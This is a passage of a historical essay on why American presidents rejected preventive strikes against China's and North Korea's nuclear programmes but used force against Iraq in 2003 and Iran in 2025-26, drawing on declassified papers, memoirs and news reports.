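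The Cornell University Press biography of Nitze, who favoured harsher action against Cuba, concludes that such action would have led Soviet forces to use nuclear weapons against American troops. That is probably too definite, because Moscow ordered its commander in Cuba during the crisis not to use nuclear weapons without permission. No one can know whether his officers would have obeyed while American forces were overrunning them, perhaps with their communications cut. But the Chiefs were recommending an invasion without knowing about the weapons most likely to turn it into a nuclear war.

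The proposed attacks count as preventive strikes, at least in their main motive. The Chiefs wanted to destroy the missiles before they were ready, and nobody at the meetings thought the Soviet Union was about to fire them. RAND includes the crisis among its American cases of preventive attack. An invasion would have been a preventive war. The blockade was neither, though it was also meant to stop a rival from gaining strength.

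Even government officials disagreed about the military danger. The Chiefs thought the missiles would substantially change the nuclear balance, while McNamara told Kennedy they would not change it at all, since the Soviet Union could already hit American cities. Kennedy also had a political motive, because he had publicly warned in September against putting such missiles in Cuba. If McNamara was right, the attack would have risked nuclear war mostly to protect the government's credibility.

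The commitment problem was also easier to handle in Cuba than in most preventive cases. The United States did not need to trust a promise about how Khrushchev would use the missiles, because he agreed to remove them and American aircraft could photograph them leaving. To bring them back, he would have had to ship them across the Atlantic again, past the American navy.

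## Why were the Chinese and North Korean nuclear programmes not attacked?

Less than three months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy was considering force against China's nuclear programme. On 10 January 1963 McGeorge Bundy told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that Cuba and the Chinese programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Bundy said Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless China agreed to stop. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the United States did not interfere.

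Thirty years later the Clinton administration planned a strike on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but did not carry it out either. Unlike President Johnson's advisers, who had decided they could accept a Chinese bomb, Clinton's did not think they could accept a North Korean one. They held the programme back for a time by other means.

### Pressure from the White House

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to show that much of the pressure for action against China came from Kennedy and Bundy. One adviser remembered that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled in 1964 that Kennedy would think aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

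The Kennedy administration did plan for action against China's nuclear programme, although Kennedy's own intentions are hard to prove and Bundy, in 1988, dismissed such discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". In February 1963 Paul Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs how to persuade or force China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. Their long list of measures, sent on 29 April, included sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, who governed Taiwan; a naval blockade; a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border; conventional air attacks on the nuclear sites; and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target. They also considered rewards, such as trade and food aid.

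The Chiefs did not recommend an attack. Curtis LeMay, who had urged Kennedy to bomb Cuba six months earlier, signed the covering memorandum as acting chairman and called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". China might sign the treaty under pressure and then break it, which is another commitment problem. The Chiefs also feared retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone. They thought Soviet cooperation could make "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence" but doubted that Moscow would cooperate. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, add that the Chiefs underestimated the split between China and the Soviet Union, because they thought Moscow still had more influence in Beijing than Washington did.

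On 31 July William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior Pentagon official, asked the Chiefs more directly to plan a conventional attack that would do the Chinese programme the most damage and delay it the longest. They finished the plan in mid-December. It required many flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Burr and Richelson are sure that civilians ignored the proposal.

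### Asking Moscow and Taipei for help

Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union would join in action against the Chinese programme, or at least not object. In May 1963 Bundy suggested a private exchange of views on China to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin instead complained about an American plan for a NATO-controlled nuclear missile fleet, which would give West Germany a share in decisions about using the missiles. Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, then sketched a series of steps against China that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. He thought Moscow would agree only if Washington dropped or greatly changed the plan for the missile fleet. Kennedy was willing to consider that, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

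One of the wilder ideas was an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote about it in his diary account of a White House meeting on 21 June 1963. The official published record of the meeting omits the passage.

In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, to Moscow to negotiate the test ban and told him to find out whether Khrushchev would "take Soviet action" against the Chinese programme or "accept U.S. action". The instruction does not mention a military strike, and some historians doubt that Kennedy had one in mind. But Harriman had written to Kennedy in January that the United States and the Soviet Union together could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". Harriman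 is therefore unlikely to have taken "action" to mean only diplomacy.

Khrushchev was not interested. He said he could not isolate China for refusing to sign the treaty when France was refusing too. He denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that the bomb would make it "more restrained", because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. His standing in the communist world would also have suffered badly if word got out that he had discussed action against another communist state, a reason he could not give Harriman.

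The Chinese Nationalists were much keener. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of their leader Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid with American transport and technical help. He told Kennedy that CIA officials thought it feasible. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, deep inland, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961, which he thought had rested more on hope than on realistic appraisal. McCone and Chiang nevertheless set up a joint group to study attacks on the nuclear sites. On 18 November, four days before Kennedy's death, Taylor circulated a paper to the other Joint Chiefs on unconventional ways to prevent or delay the Chinese bomb.

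### Robert Johnson's case against a strike

No civilian had closely studied whether an attack was a good idea until Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, wrote *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson 1964), dated 14 April. He built on his October 1963 study of what a Chinese bomb would change.

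Robert Johnson thought a Chinese bomb would change very little militarily. The United States could devastate China, while China would be unable to reach the United States for many years. He thought Chinese leaders wanted the bomb to deter an attack on their own territory, and were very unlikely to use it first unless the mainland was under serious attack. Even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" (quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, 2017). To become a nuclear power of the first rank, China would have to become a major industrial country, and it would then have more to lose in a war. Johnson took the political effects more seriously, because frightened neighbours might accommodate China, but he thought American reassurance could deal with most of that.

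In the toy model's terms, he was arguing that *q*, the declining state's chance of winning a later war, would barely fall. If he was right, most of the motive for a preventive strike disappeared, regardless of how many bombers were available.

He then asked whether the United States knew what to hit. It had identified two production sites, a plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and two other suspicious areas. Analysts expected to finish a first set of photographs covering the whole country within a year, but some would be out of date, and a plutonium reactor is small and easy to miss. Research laboratories were even harder to identify because they often look like any other building from the air. Even a successful attack might therefore leave China able to test a bomb within a few years.

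Robert Johnson estimated that an attack would "at best" put the facilities out of operation for perhaps four to five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and the United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. To do more lasting harm, the United States would have to destroy the laboratories and probably kill the scientists, which would be even harder to justify. Even the best-case delay is barely above the toy model's break-even point, so missing a few targets could bring it below.

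Finally, Robert Johnson ruled out a simple "power play", even one carried out jointly with the Soviet Union, because the political damage would be too great. He looked instead for a justification that other countries might accept. A major Chinese attack on a neighbour would provide one, but he thought this the least likely kind of Chinese military action, and Chinese support for the guerrillas in South Vietnam was not enough. A treaty that China openly flouted might provide another, but China would probably have tested a bomb before governments finished negotiating it. Washington was also telling Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would not matter much, so it would have trouble explaining why it had bombed China to prevent one.

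He thought a secret raid was the most politically feasible option, but was unsure it would work. He thought a hundred Nationalist saboteurs could badly damage a plant without completely destroying it. Attacking Lanzhou as well as Baotou would require two teams to strike at nearly the same time. China might also retaliate against Taiwan.

He could not resolve a conflict over timing. Militarily, the best time to attack was early, before China had any bombs to hide or fire back, but politically it was after some Chinese aggression, which might never come. He concluded that a Chinese bomb was not important enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks", and that any attack on the sites should normally be part of a wider response to Chinese aggression.

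Robert Johnson also took the case for a strike seriously in his paper. Stopping the Chinese programme would have removed India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and possibly Japan's. George Rathjens, an arms control official who reviewed the paper in December 1964, thought Johnson had given this too little weight. Rathjens also argued that the United States would suffer much more than China would from losing two or three of its largest cities. This was a good reason to worry that even a few Chinese missiles might one day make an American president hesitate to defend an ally. But it did not show that Chinese leaders would risk their own country's destruction by firing first, which was the main point in dispute.

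### The decision of September 1964

The evidence is too weak to credit the State Department with preventing a nuclear war, as The Diplomat's title does. Rusk liked the earlier study, and a White House aide, Robert Komer, saw at once that it left "less incentive" to attack. Rusk put a short summary in President Johnson's evening reading on 1 May 1964. But the full April paper in the Johnson library has no mark showing that the president read it, and not all his advisers accepted its conclusions. Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of Robert Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much".

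Bundy's position is unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that he wrote "I'm for this" on a memorandum about a possible strike. Burr and Richelson describe a similar note but cannot tell whether he was supporting an attack or only more work on the question.

On 15 September 1964, Bundy, Rusk, McCone and McNamara met for lunch at the State Department. McCone (1964), *Memorandum for the Record*, lists first the need for better photographs of Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. They agreed that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the sites only if fighting broke out with China or if the Soviet Union joined the attack. President Johnson approved this the same day. Ten days later, Bundy raised the subject again with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who took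 a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either of their countries.

Robert Johnson's paper probably helped President Johnson decide to wait by making inaction look safe, but the president had other reasons too. He was running for election as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, he did not want the conflict in Vietnam to become a war with China, and the Soviet Union was indifferent.

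### How the forecasts fared

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. In August, American intelligence analysts had predicted that China would not test a bomb before 1965, because they expected it to use plutonium and thought China did not yet have enough. Fallout from the test showed that the bomb had used uranium instead. The plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson and the analysts had believed unfinished, had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January.

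He was right about the danger of missing targets, and that danger was greater than he knew. Baotou made uranium compounds for the enrichment process and had no plutonium reactor, so the commando raid that Chiang proposed would have left Lanzhou running. By August, workers at Jiuquan, a third complex, had assembled the device that China was about to test, so bombing Baotou and Lanzhou then would not have stopped the test.

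His forecast of Chinese behaviour also held up well. On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but used nuclear weapons in neither conflict. Richard Betts, a political scientist quoted in Record's *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, says that American arguments for preventive war against the Soviet Union and Mao's China "proved terribly wrong".

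The alarming forecasts were much less accurate. As Burr (2014) recounts in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, a Pentagon office warned in October 1964 that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might threaten 100 million American lives. In 1965 naval intelligence expected China to have missile submarines within a few years. Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, and other navy officials proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

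The worry about India was better founded, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974. China also eventually became the great industrial and nuclear power that Robert Johnson thought a distant prospect. An advocate of attack could blame that on the decision to wait, but a strike in 1964 would have delayed China's nuclear programme by only four or five years and given China a stronger reason to build a large arsenal.

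### Yongbyon, 1994

In 1994 the Clinton administration knew much more about its target. International inspectors had visited the reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. The CIA thought North Korea might already have enough for one or two bombs. That May it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods, from which it could extract enough plutonium for five or six more.

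William Perry, the secretary of defense, had the Pentagon prepare a strike on the site with conventional precision weapons. In a 2002 *Washington Post* article, *Back to the Brink*, Perry and Ashton Carter, one of his assistant secretaries, wrote that they had been highly confident the strike would destroy the reactor without spreading radioactive material. But it could not have destroyed plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden elsewhere.

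Perry was more worried about how North Korea would respond. It had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul, and about 37,000 American troops were stationed in the South. He and the commanders thought a strike could well start a general war, which they were sure they would win, but with terrible losses.

On 19 May Perry, General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Gary Luck, the commander in Korea, gave Clinton their casualty estimate for a war in Korea. They estimated that 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers would be killed or wounded in the first ninety days, along with a great many North Koreans and civilians, the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas*. Luck thought a full-scale war might kill a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans. He based this on the experience of Vietnam and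 the Gulf War and on what modern weapons would do in crowded cities.

All these figures describe a full war, however it began. They do not include the probability that a strike on Yongbyon would cause one, which nobody could calculate. But the projected losses were so large that even a low probability was a strong reason not to strike. At one chance in ten, the military's estimate implies about 5,200 American and 49,000 South Korean expected military casualties, and the strike might still have left North Korea with a bomb.

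Perry therefore treated the strike as a last resort and recommended sanctions first. Sanctions were also risky, because North Korea had announced that it would regard them as an act of war. On 16 June he and Shalikashvili presented Clinton with three ways to reinforce South Korea. They favoured the middle one, which would have sent about 10,000 more troops with extra aircraft and ships. Reinforcements were meant to deter an invasion by making it less likely to succeed, but they could also provoke one. North Korea had watched the United States build up its forces for months before attacking Iraq in 1991, and might attack before a similar build-up was complete.

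Clinton had not yet chosen when Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang. Carter, a former president, was there as a private citizen with Clinton's reluctant consent. He said he was about to announce on television that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, would freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay. Some of Clinton's advisers were furious, but they used the offer to demand that North Korea also leave the reactor unfuelled and the used rods unprocessed, and Kim accepted.

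In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. It broke down after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

### The "bloody nose" debate of 2017

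By 2017 North Korea was testing missiles that could reach the United States. That August H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, said the president would find such a threat intolerable and that the military options included a preventive war. Officials and journalists also discussed a much smaller attack, nicknamed a "bloody nose", which might hit a single missile site to show that the United States was serious. White House officials later denied having such a strategy.

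The smaller strike would have depended almost entirely on how Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, reacted to it. Victor Cha, a Korea expert whom the White House had considered for ambassador in Seoul, asked in the *Washington Post* in January 2018 why Kim would hold back after the United States had bombed him if he was too reckless to be deterred by threats. He also thought a strike would only delay a programme buried in places American planners did not know about. The Joint Staff had already told members of Congress that only a ground invasion could find and destroy all of North Korea's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Trump did not order a strike, and in June 2018 he met Kim in Singapore.

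### Why the two governments held back

American intelligence had different gaps in the two cases. In 1964 the United States misunderstood what the main Chinese plants did, and better photographs would have helped. In 1994 it understood Yongbyon well but did not know where any earlier plutonium had gone, and photographs could not have found a few kilograms of metal in a North Korean tunnel.

The threat of retaliation mattered far more in Korea than in China. In 1964 China could not hit the United States, though it could have attacked Taiwan or American bases in Asia. North Korea could threaten Seoul with ordinary artillery, so it had a powerful deterrent before it had a usable nuclear arsenal. In the toy model, the temptation to attack is greatest before a rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, but this holds only if the rival has no other way to inflict heavy losses.

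America's allies wanted different things in the two cases. Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack on the Chinese sites after the test, and Washington turned him down. In 1994 Kim Young-sam, the South Korean president, feared a war that would destroy Seoul, and later claimed to have told Clinton that he would not commit a single South Korean soldier to it. He could not forbid Clinton to act, but American forces would have had to fight from his territory and alongside his army.

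Diplomacy explains most of the remaining difference. Clinton did not have to choose between a war and a North Korean arsenal in June 1994, because Kim Il Sung offered a freeze that inspectors could check. Nobody knows what Clinton would have done without that offer. President Johnson had no such offer from China and no diplomatic relations with it, and his government never seriously tried the rewards the Chiefs had listed in 1963. He let the test go ahead knowing it would give China the bomb, so his decision is the clearer case of a president choosing to live with a rival's nuclear weapons.

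## Why did presidents choose preventive force against Iraq and Iran?

George W. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003. Donald Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 he went to war with Iran alongside Israel. Both presidents said they were stopping a hostile government before it became more dangerous. Earlier presidents had rejected roughly the same argument for attacking the Soviet Union, China or North Korea. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and supporters of an attack could also point to an Israeli raid that seemed to have worked.

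### What the raid on Osirak achieved

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad. They wrecked the reactor in about two minutes, and all the aircraft returned safely. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel struck before the Iraqis had started the reactor, because bombing a running one could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The United States joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning the raid.

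How much the raid slowed Iraq is less certain. Osirak would have been an awkward place to make plutonium in secret, because French technicians worked there and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had the right to inspect it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, draws on Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. Iraqi scientists turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than the plutonium route. They ran the programme badly, but ten years later they were close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though former colleagues have disputed much of his account.

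Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb and that Israel set him back a decade. If Osirak had operated through the 1980s, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander in writing for making that war easier.

The argument cannot be settled, because nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor, but Braut-Hegghammer has the better evidence about what he did after the raid. The raid gained time, but the new programme was harder to find. American bombers missed much of it in 1991, and inspectors uncovered and dismantled it only after Iraq had lost the war.

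### The case for invading Iraq

The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed how American leaders thought about unlikely dangers. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Cheney, by then vice president, said that if there was even a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond. A government that follows this rule stops weighing the chance that a threat is real against the consequences of attacking, so almost any suspicion can justify a war.

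Bush's public case for invading Iraq rested on reasoning similar to Cheney's, although Cheney was not talking about Iraq. In June 2002 Bush told graduating officers at West Point that if the country waited for threats to materialise fully, it would have waited too long. The National Security Strategy made this reasoning general policy that September.

American intelligence agencies described the specific threat in an estimate for Congress that October. They wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a bomb before the end of the decade. The State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. Experts at the Energy Department thought some aluminium tubes, which were the main physical evidence for it, were probably for rockets.

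The agencies were much less worried that Saddam would attack the United States. On 7 October the CIA sent Congress part of a senior intelligence officer's secret testimony. He had said that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with such weapons in the foreseeable future, but that the likelihood was "pretty high" if an American invasion left him with nothing to lose. If he had the weapons, an invasion was therefore the thing most likely to make him use them. Supporters of the war answered with the preventive argument that facing a nuclear-armed Saddam in a few years would be far worse.

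Within days, the House authorised force by 296 to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23, less than a month before the midterm elections. The resolution let Bush decide whether and when to attack.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that after three months inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Bush did not believe Saddam was cooperating, and American forces invaded on 20 March.

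### Rumsfeld, the war plan and General Shinseki

Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, already had a war plan for Iraq that called for several hundred thousand troops. In November 2001 Bush asked Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, to have it updated. Rumsfeld thought the plan was slow and out of date. *Cobra II* (2006), by the journalist Michael Gordon and the retired marine general Bernard Trainor, describes how Rumsfeld pressed General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, through successive versions for a smaller force and a shorter build-up. Rumsfeld's questions shaped the plan that Franks's staff wrote, and he later controlled which units deployed.

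A smaller force took Baghdad in three weeks but could not keep order afterwards. General Eric Shinseki, the army chief of staff, had suggested as much in February, when he told a Senate committee that an occupation would need "something on the order of several hundred thousand" soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, called such estimates "wildly off the mark".

Shinseki had only given an estimate when asked for one, though people often remember him as an opponent of the war. General Gregory Newbold was the clearer dissenter. He was director of operations for the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and he retired in 2002, partly because he opposed the invasion. In 2006 he wrote that he regretted not having challenged it more openly.

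After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of mostly American inspectors, searched the country for the weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led it, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. He also concluded that Saddam hoped to resume the work once the UN lifted its sanctions. Supporters of the war took this as proof that he was still dangerous, but it also means the sanctions and inspections had been working.

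Duelfer found that Saddam had stayed ambiguous about his weapons partly because he feared Iran. Proving to the world that he was disarmed would have shown Iran too. This fits Fearon's account of war well, since Saddam had a strong reason to hide his weakness even though revealing it might have saved him.

Nearly 4,500 American service members and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in Iraq before the troops left in December 2011. The war seems to have made Bush more careful about evidence. In 2007 Israel asked him to bomb a reactor in the Syrian desert. The CIA was sure it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies said it was a weapons programme. Israel bombed the reactor that September, and Syria did not retaliate.

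### The strikes of June 2025

Fordow, near the Iranian city of Qom, is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters in June 2025 that an officer at a Pentagon agency had begun studying the site in 2009. For fifteen years that officer and a colleague worked on how to destroy it, and they helped develop a 30,000-pound bomb that could reach it. Only American B-2 bombers could carry the bomb in combat, so Israel could not destroy Fordow this way on its own.

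Several presidents had this option or an earlier version of it and did not use it. President Obama chose a deal instead, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Trump left that deal in 2018. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that weapons designers want, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of it, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. But in March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, had told Congress that US intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon. When asked about this in June, Trump said he did not care what she had said.

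Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. Its aircraft destroyed much of Iran's air defence, which made an American raid far less dangerous. On 19 June the White House announced that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack, and he decided to do so within two days. Seven B-2s dropped twelve large bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

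Trump said that night that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated, with low confidence, that they had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, and its assessment leaked within days. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, then said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. In July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months.

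These estimates partly measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild Fordow but only months to set up a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in an unmonitored building. The uranium it had already enriched mattered most, and no one could say with confidence where all of it was.

In the toy model, the declining state is worse off by 7.2 if it faces a dangerous rival instead of a harmless one, so a two-year delay is worth (1 − 0.9²) × 7.2, or about 1.4. A strike that delayed the rival by two years would be worthwhile only if it did the state less harm than that. At first the American strike on Iran seemed to meet that condition. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, but it gave warning first and killed no one. A ceasefire followed the next day. The Senate then voted 53 to 47 against requiring Trump to get its approval for further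 attacks.

### How the 2026 war began

The strikes made Iran's programme smaller but also much harder to monitor, because Iran afterwards stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites. On 27 February 2026 the IAEA told governments that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching, or say how much enriched uranium it had or where. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material, but inspectors could not establish the vehicles' purpose. Iran had told the agency that ordinary inspections were impossible under the threat of attack.

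By then Trump had sent the largest American force to the region since 2003 and given Iran a deadline. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had argued for war at the White House on 11 February. He reportedly said that victory was nearly certain, that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and that renewed protests would bring down its government. American officials were more doubtful, and one intelligence assessment reportedly called the plan for regime change "farcical".

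General Caine raised practical problems at a White House meeting, according to a *Washington Post* account summarised in Stephen N R's *Why the Pentagon is warning Trump that Iran strikes carry serious risks*. He warned that the United States was short of important munitions after helping to defend Israel and Ukraine. Destroying Iran's missiles alone would mean hitting hundreds of scattered targets, and toppling the government could mean thousands. Several Gulf states did not want American aircraft to attack from their territory or airspace. Trump denied that Caine was against military action and wrote that a war would be "easily won".

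Both descriptions of Caine may be accurate. According to Antena 3's *Trupele americane vor fi în mare pericol dacă atacă Iranul*, a Romanian report on the same *Post* article, his office said he confidentially gives civilian leaders options and explains the risks of each. Someone familiar with his thinking said he would support whatever Trump decided and did not want to be seen ruling anything out. Officials took him seriously because he had overseen the 2025 strikes and the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but those successes may also have made his warnings easier to discount.

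People who followed the last talks disagree about whether a settlement was close. On 27 February the Omani foreign minister, who was mediating, said Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and to accept full inspection. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, described an Iranian team that insisted on its right to enrich and boasted that its uranium could make eleven bombs. Diplomats familiar with the talks said Witkoff had misrepresented them. Talks were due to resume on 2 March, but Trump ordered the attack on the afternoon of 27 February.

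American and Israeli aircraft began bombing the next morning. They killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and several other senior officials.

### Was the 2026 war preventive?

Trump and his officials said the war was meant to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, keep it from getting a nuclear weapon and stop its support for armed groups abroad. Trump also called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Israel Katz, the Israeli defence minister, called the attack "pre-emptive".

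Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, made the most careful argument that the threat was imminent. He said that Israel was about to attack Iran and that Iran would then have hit American bases, so the United States had to strike first. But by this account Iran would have been retaliating for a war that an American ally was about to start. Trump could have tried to stop Israel, which depended heavily on American weapons and help. He denied that Israel had forced him to act and said that in his opinion Iran was going to attack first. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed, said there was no evidence of this.

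The nuclear and missile arguments for attacking Iran were preventive. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not expect Iran to be able to build a missile that could reach the United States until 2035, and analysts had not found that Iran was making a nuclear weapon. The missing uranium was a more urgent worry, but its unknown location was not evidence that Iran was about to use it. The war was mainly preventive, though overthrowing the Iranian government was a further aim. It would be very hard to defend under the strict legal test of an imminent attack.

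Congress had debated Iran without reaching a position, and Trump went to war without the kind of vote Bush had obtained in 2002. Members of both parties then helped block an attempt to stop him under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law meant to limit wars that presidents start alone.

### From the ceasefire to the stalemate

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, where it hit targets including airports, energy plants and commercial data centres. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, and fuel prices rose around the world. A ceasefire began on 8 April. When talks failed a few days later, the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

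In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. The Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The signatories disagreed almost at once about what it meant. Iran International's *Iran intentions not enough without strong inspections, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Grossi said inspectors would need access, while Tehran suggested that the main nuclear sites would stay closed until a final deal.

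The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked ships in the strait. Trump restored the blockade, launched new strikes and threatened to bomb power plants and bridges unless Iran returned to negotiations (The Straits Times, *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets*, 2026).

Caine was by then looking for a way out of the war. He told senior officials privately that air power alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's aims, according to Ynet's *Trump's top general seeks Iran war 'off-ramp' as US military options narrow* (2026). According to Isaacson's *Gen. Caine warns Trump* (2026), which retells the underlying CNN report in more detail, Caine took his worries to Rubio, Ratcliffe and Vice President JD Vance, and raised the shortage of munitions with Trump at a meeting in late July. One source recalled him saying there that American forces could "absolutely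 wreck" Iran's if ordered to. The White House replied that Caine gave the president unbiased information and a range of options. The accounts of Caine's private remarks come from unnamed sources, but he had told Congress publicly in April that air power has limits.

Trump later seems to have accepted part of this. A mid-November Reuters report carried in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) says he had held off on more bombing because he was persuaded that it would not change the outcome and might provoke attacks on the Gulf's energy industry. He relied on the blockade instead.

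In early December the strait was still dangerous and the war had no settlement. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran would not bargain over its seven conditions for reopening the strait and the American blockade had turned back 163 vessels. Oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

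### What is known about the uranium

The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 war, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. During 2026 it reported that it still did not know how much there was, where it was or whether enrichment had stopped. European and other Western officials told Reuters in November that a significant part of the stockpile was probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. Nobody could check the intelligence reports they relied on, because Iran refused to readmit inspectors while the war went on.

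One European official, briefed by his country's intelligence agency, said the campaign had strengthened Iran's hardliners and made the nuclear problem worse. Another said Iran now had every incentive to build a secret programme to protect itself against the next attack. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq reacted in much the same way after the attack on Osirak, but it is too early to say that Iran has made that choice. Trump's supporters can fairly answer that the bombing damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and that the blockade has left it much poorer.

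Negotiators on both sides faced a commitment problem. According to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would get rid of its uranium stockpile and never resume enrichment. Abbas Araghchi, the Iranian foreign minister, was willing to discuss the uranium but not to send it abroad. He asked what an agreement was worth if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed. Iran feared that a stronger state would attack again after Iran had given up the material that might one day deter it, which is the reverse of a declining state's fear.

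### What differed from the earlier refusals

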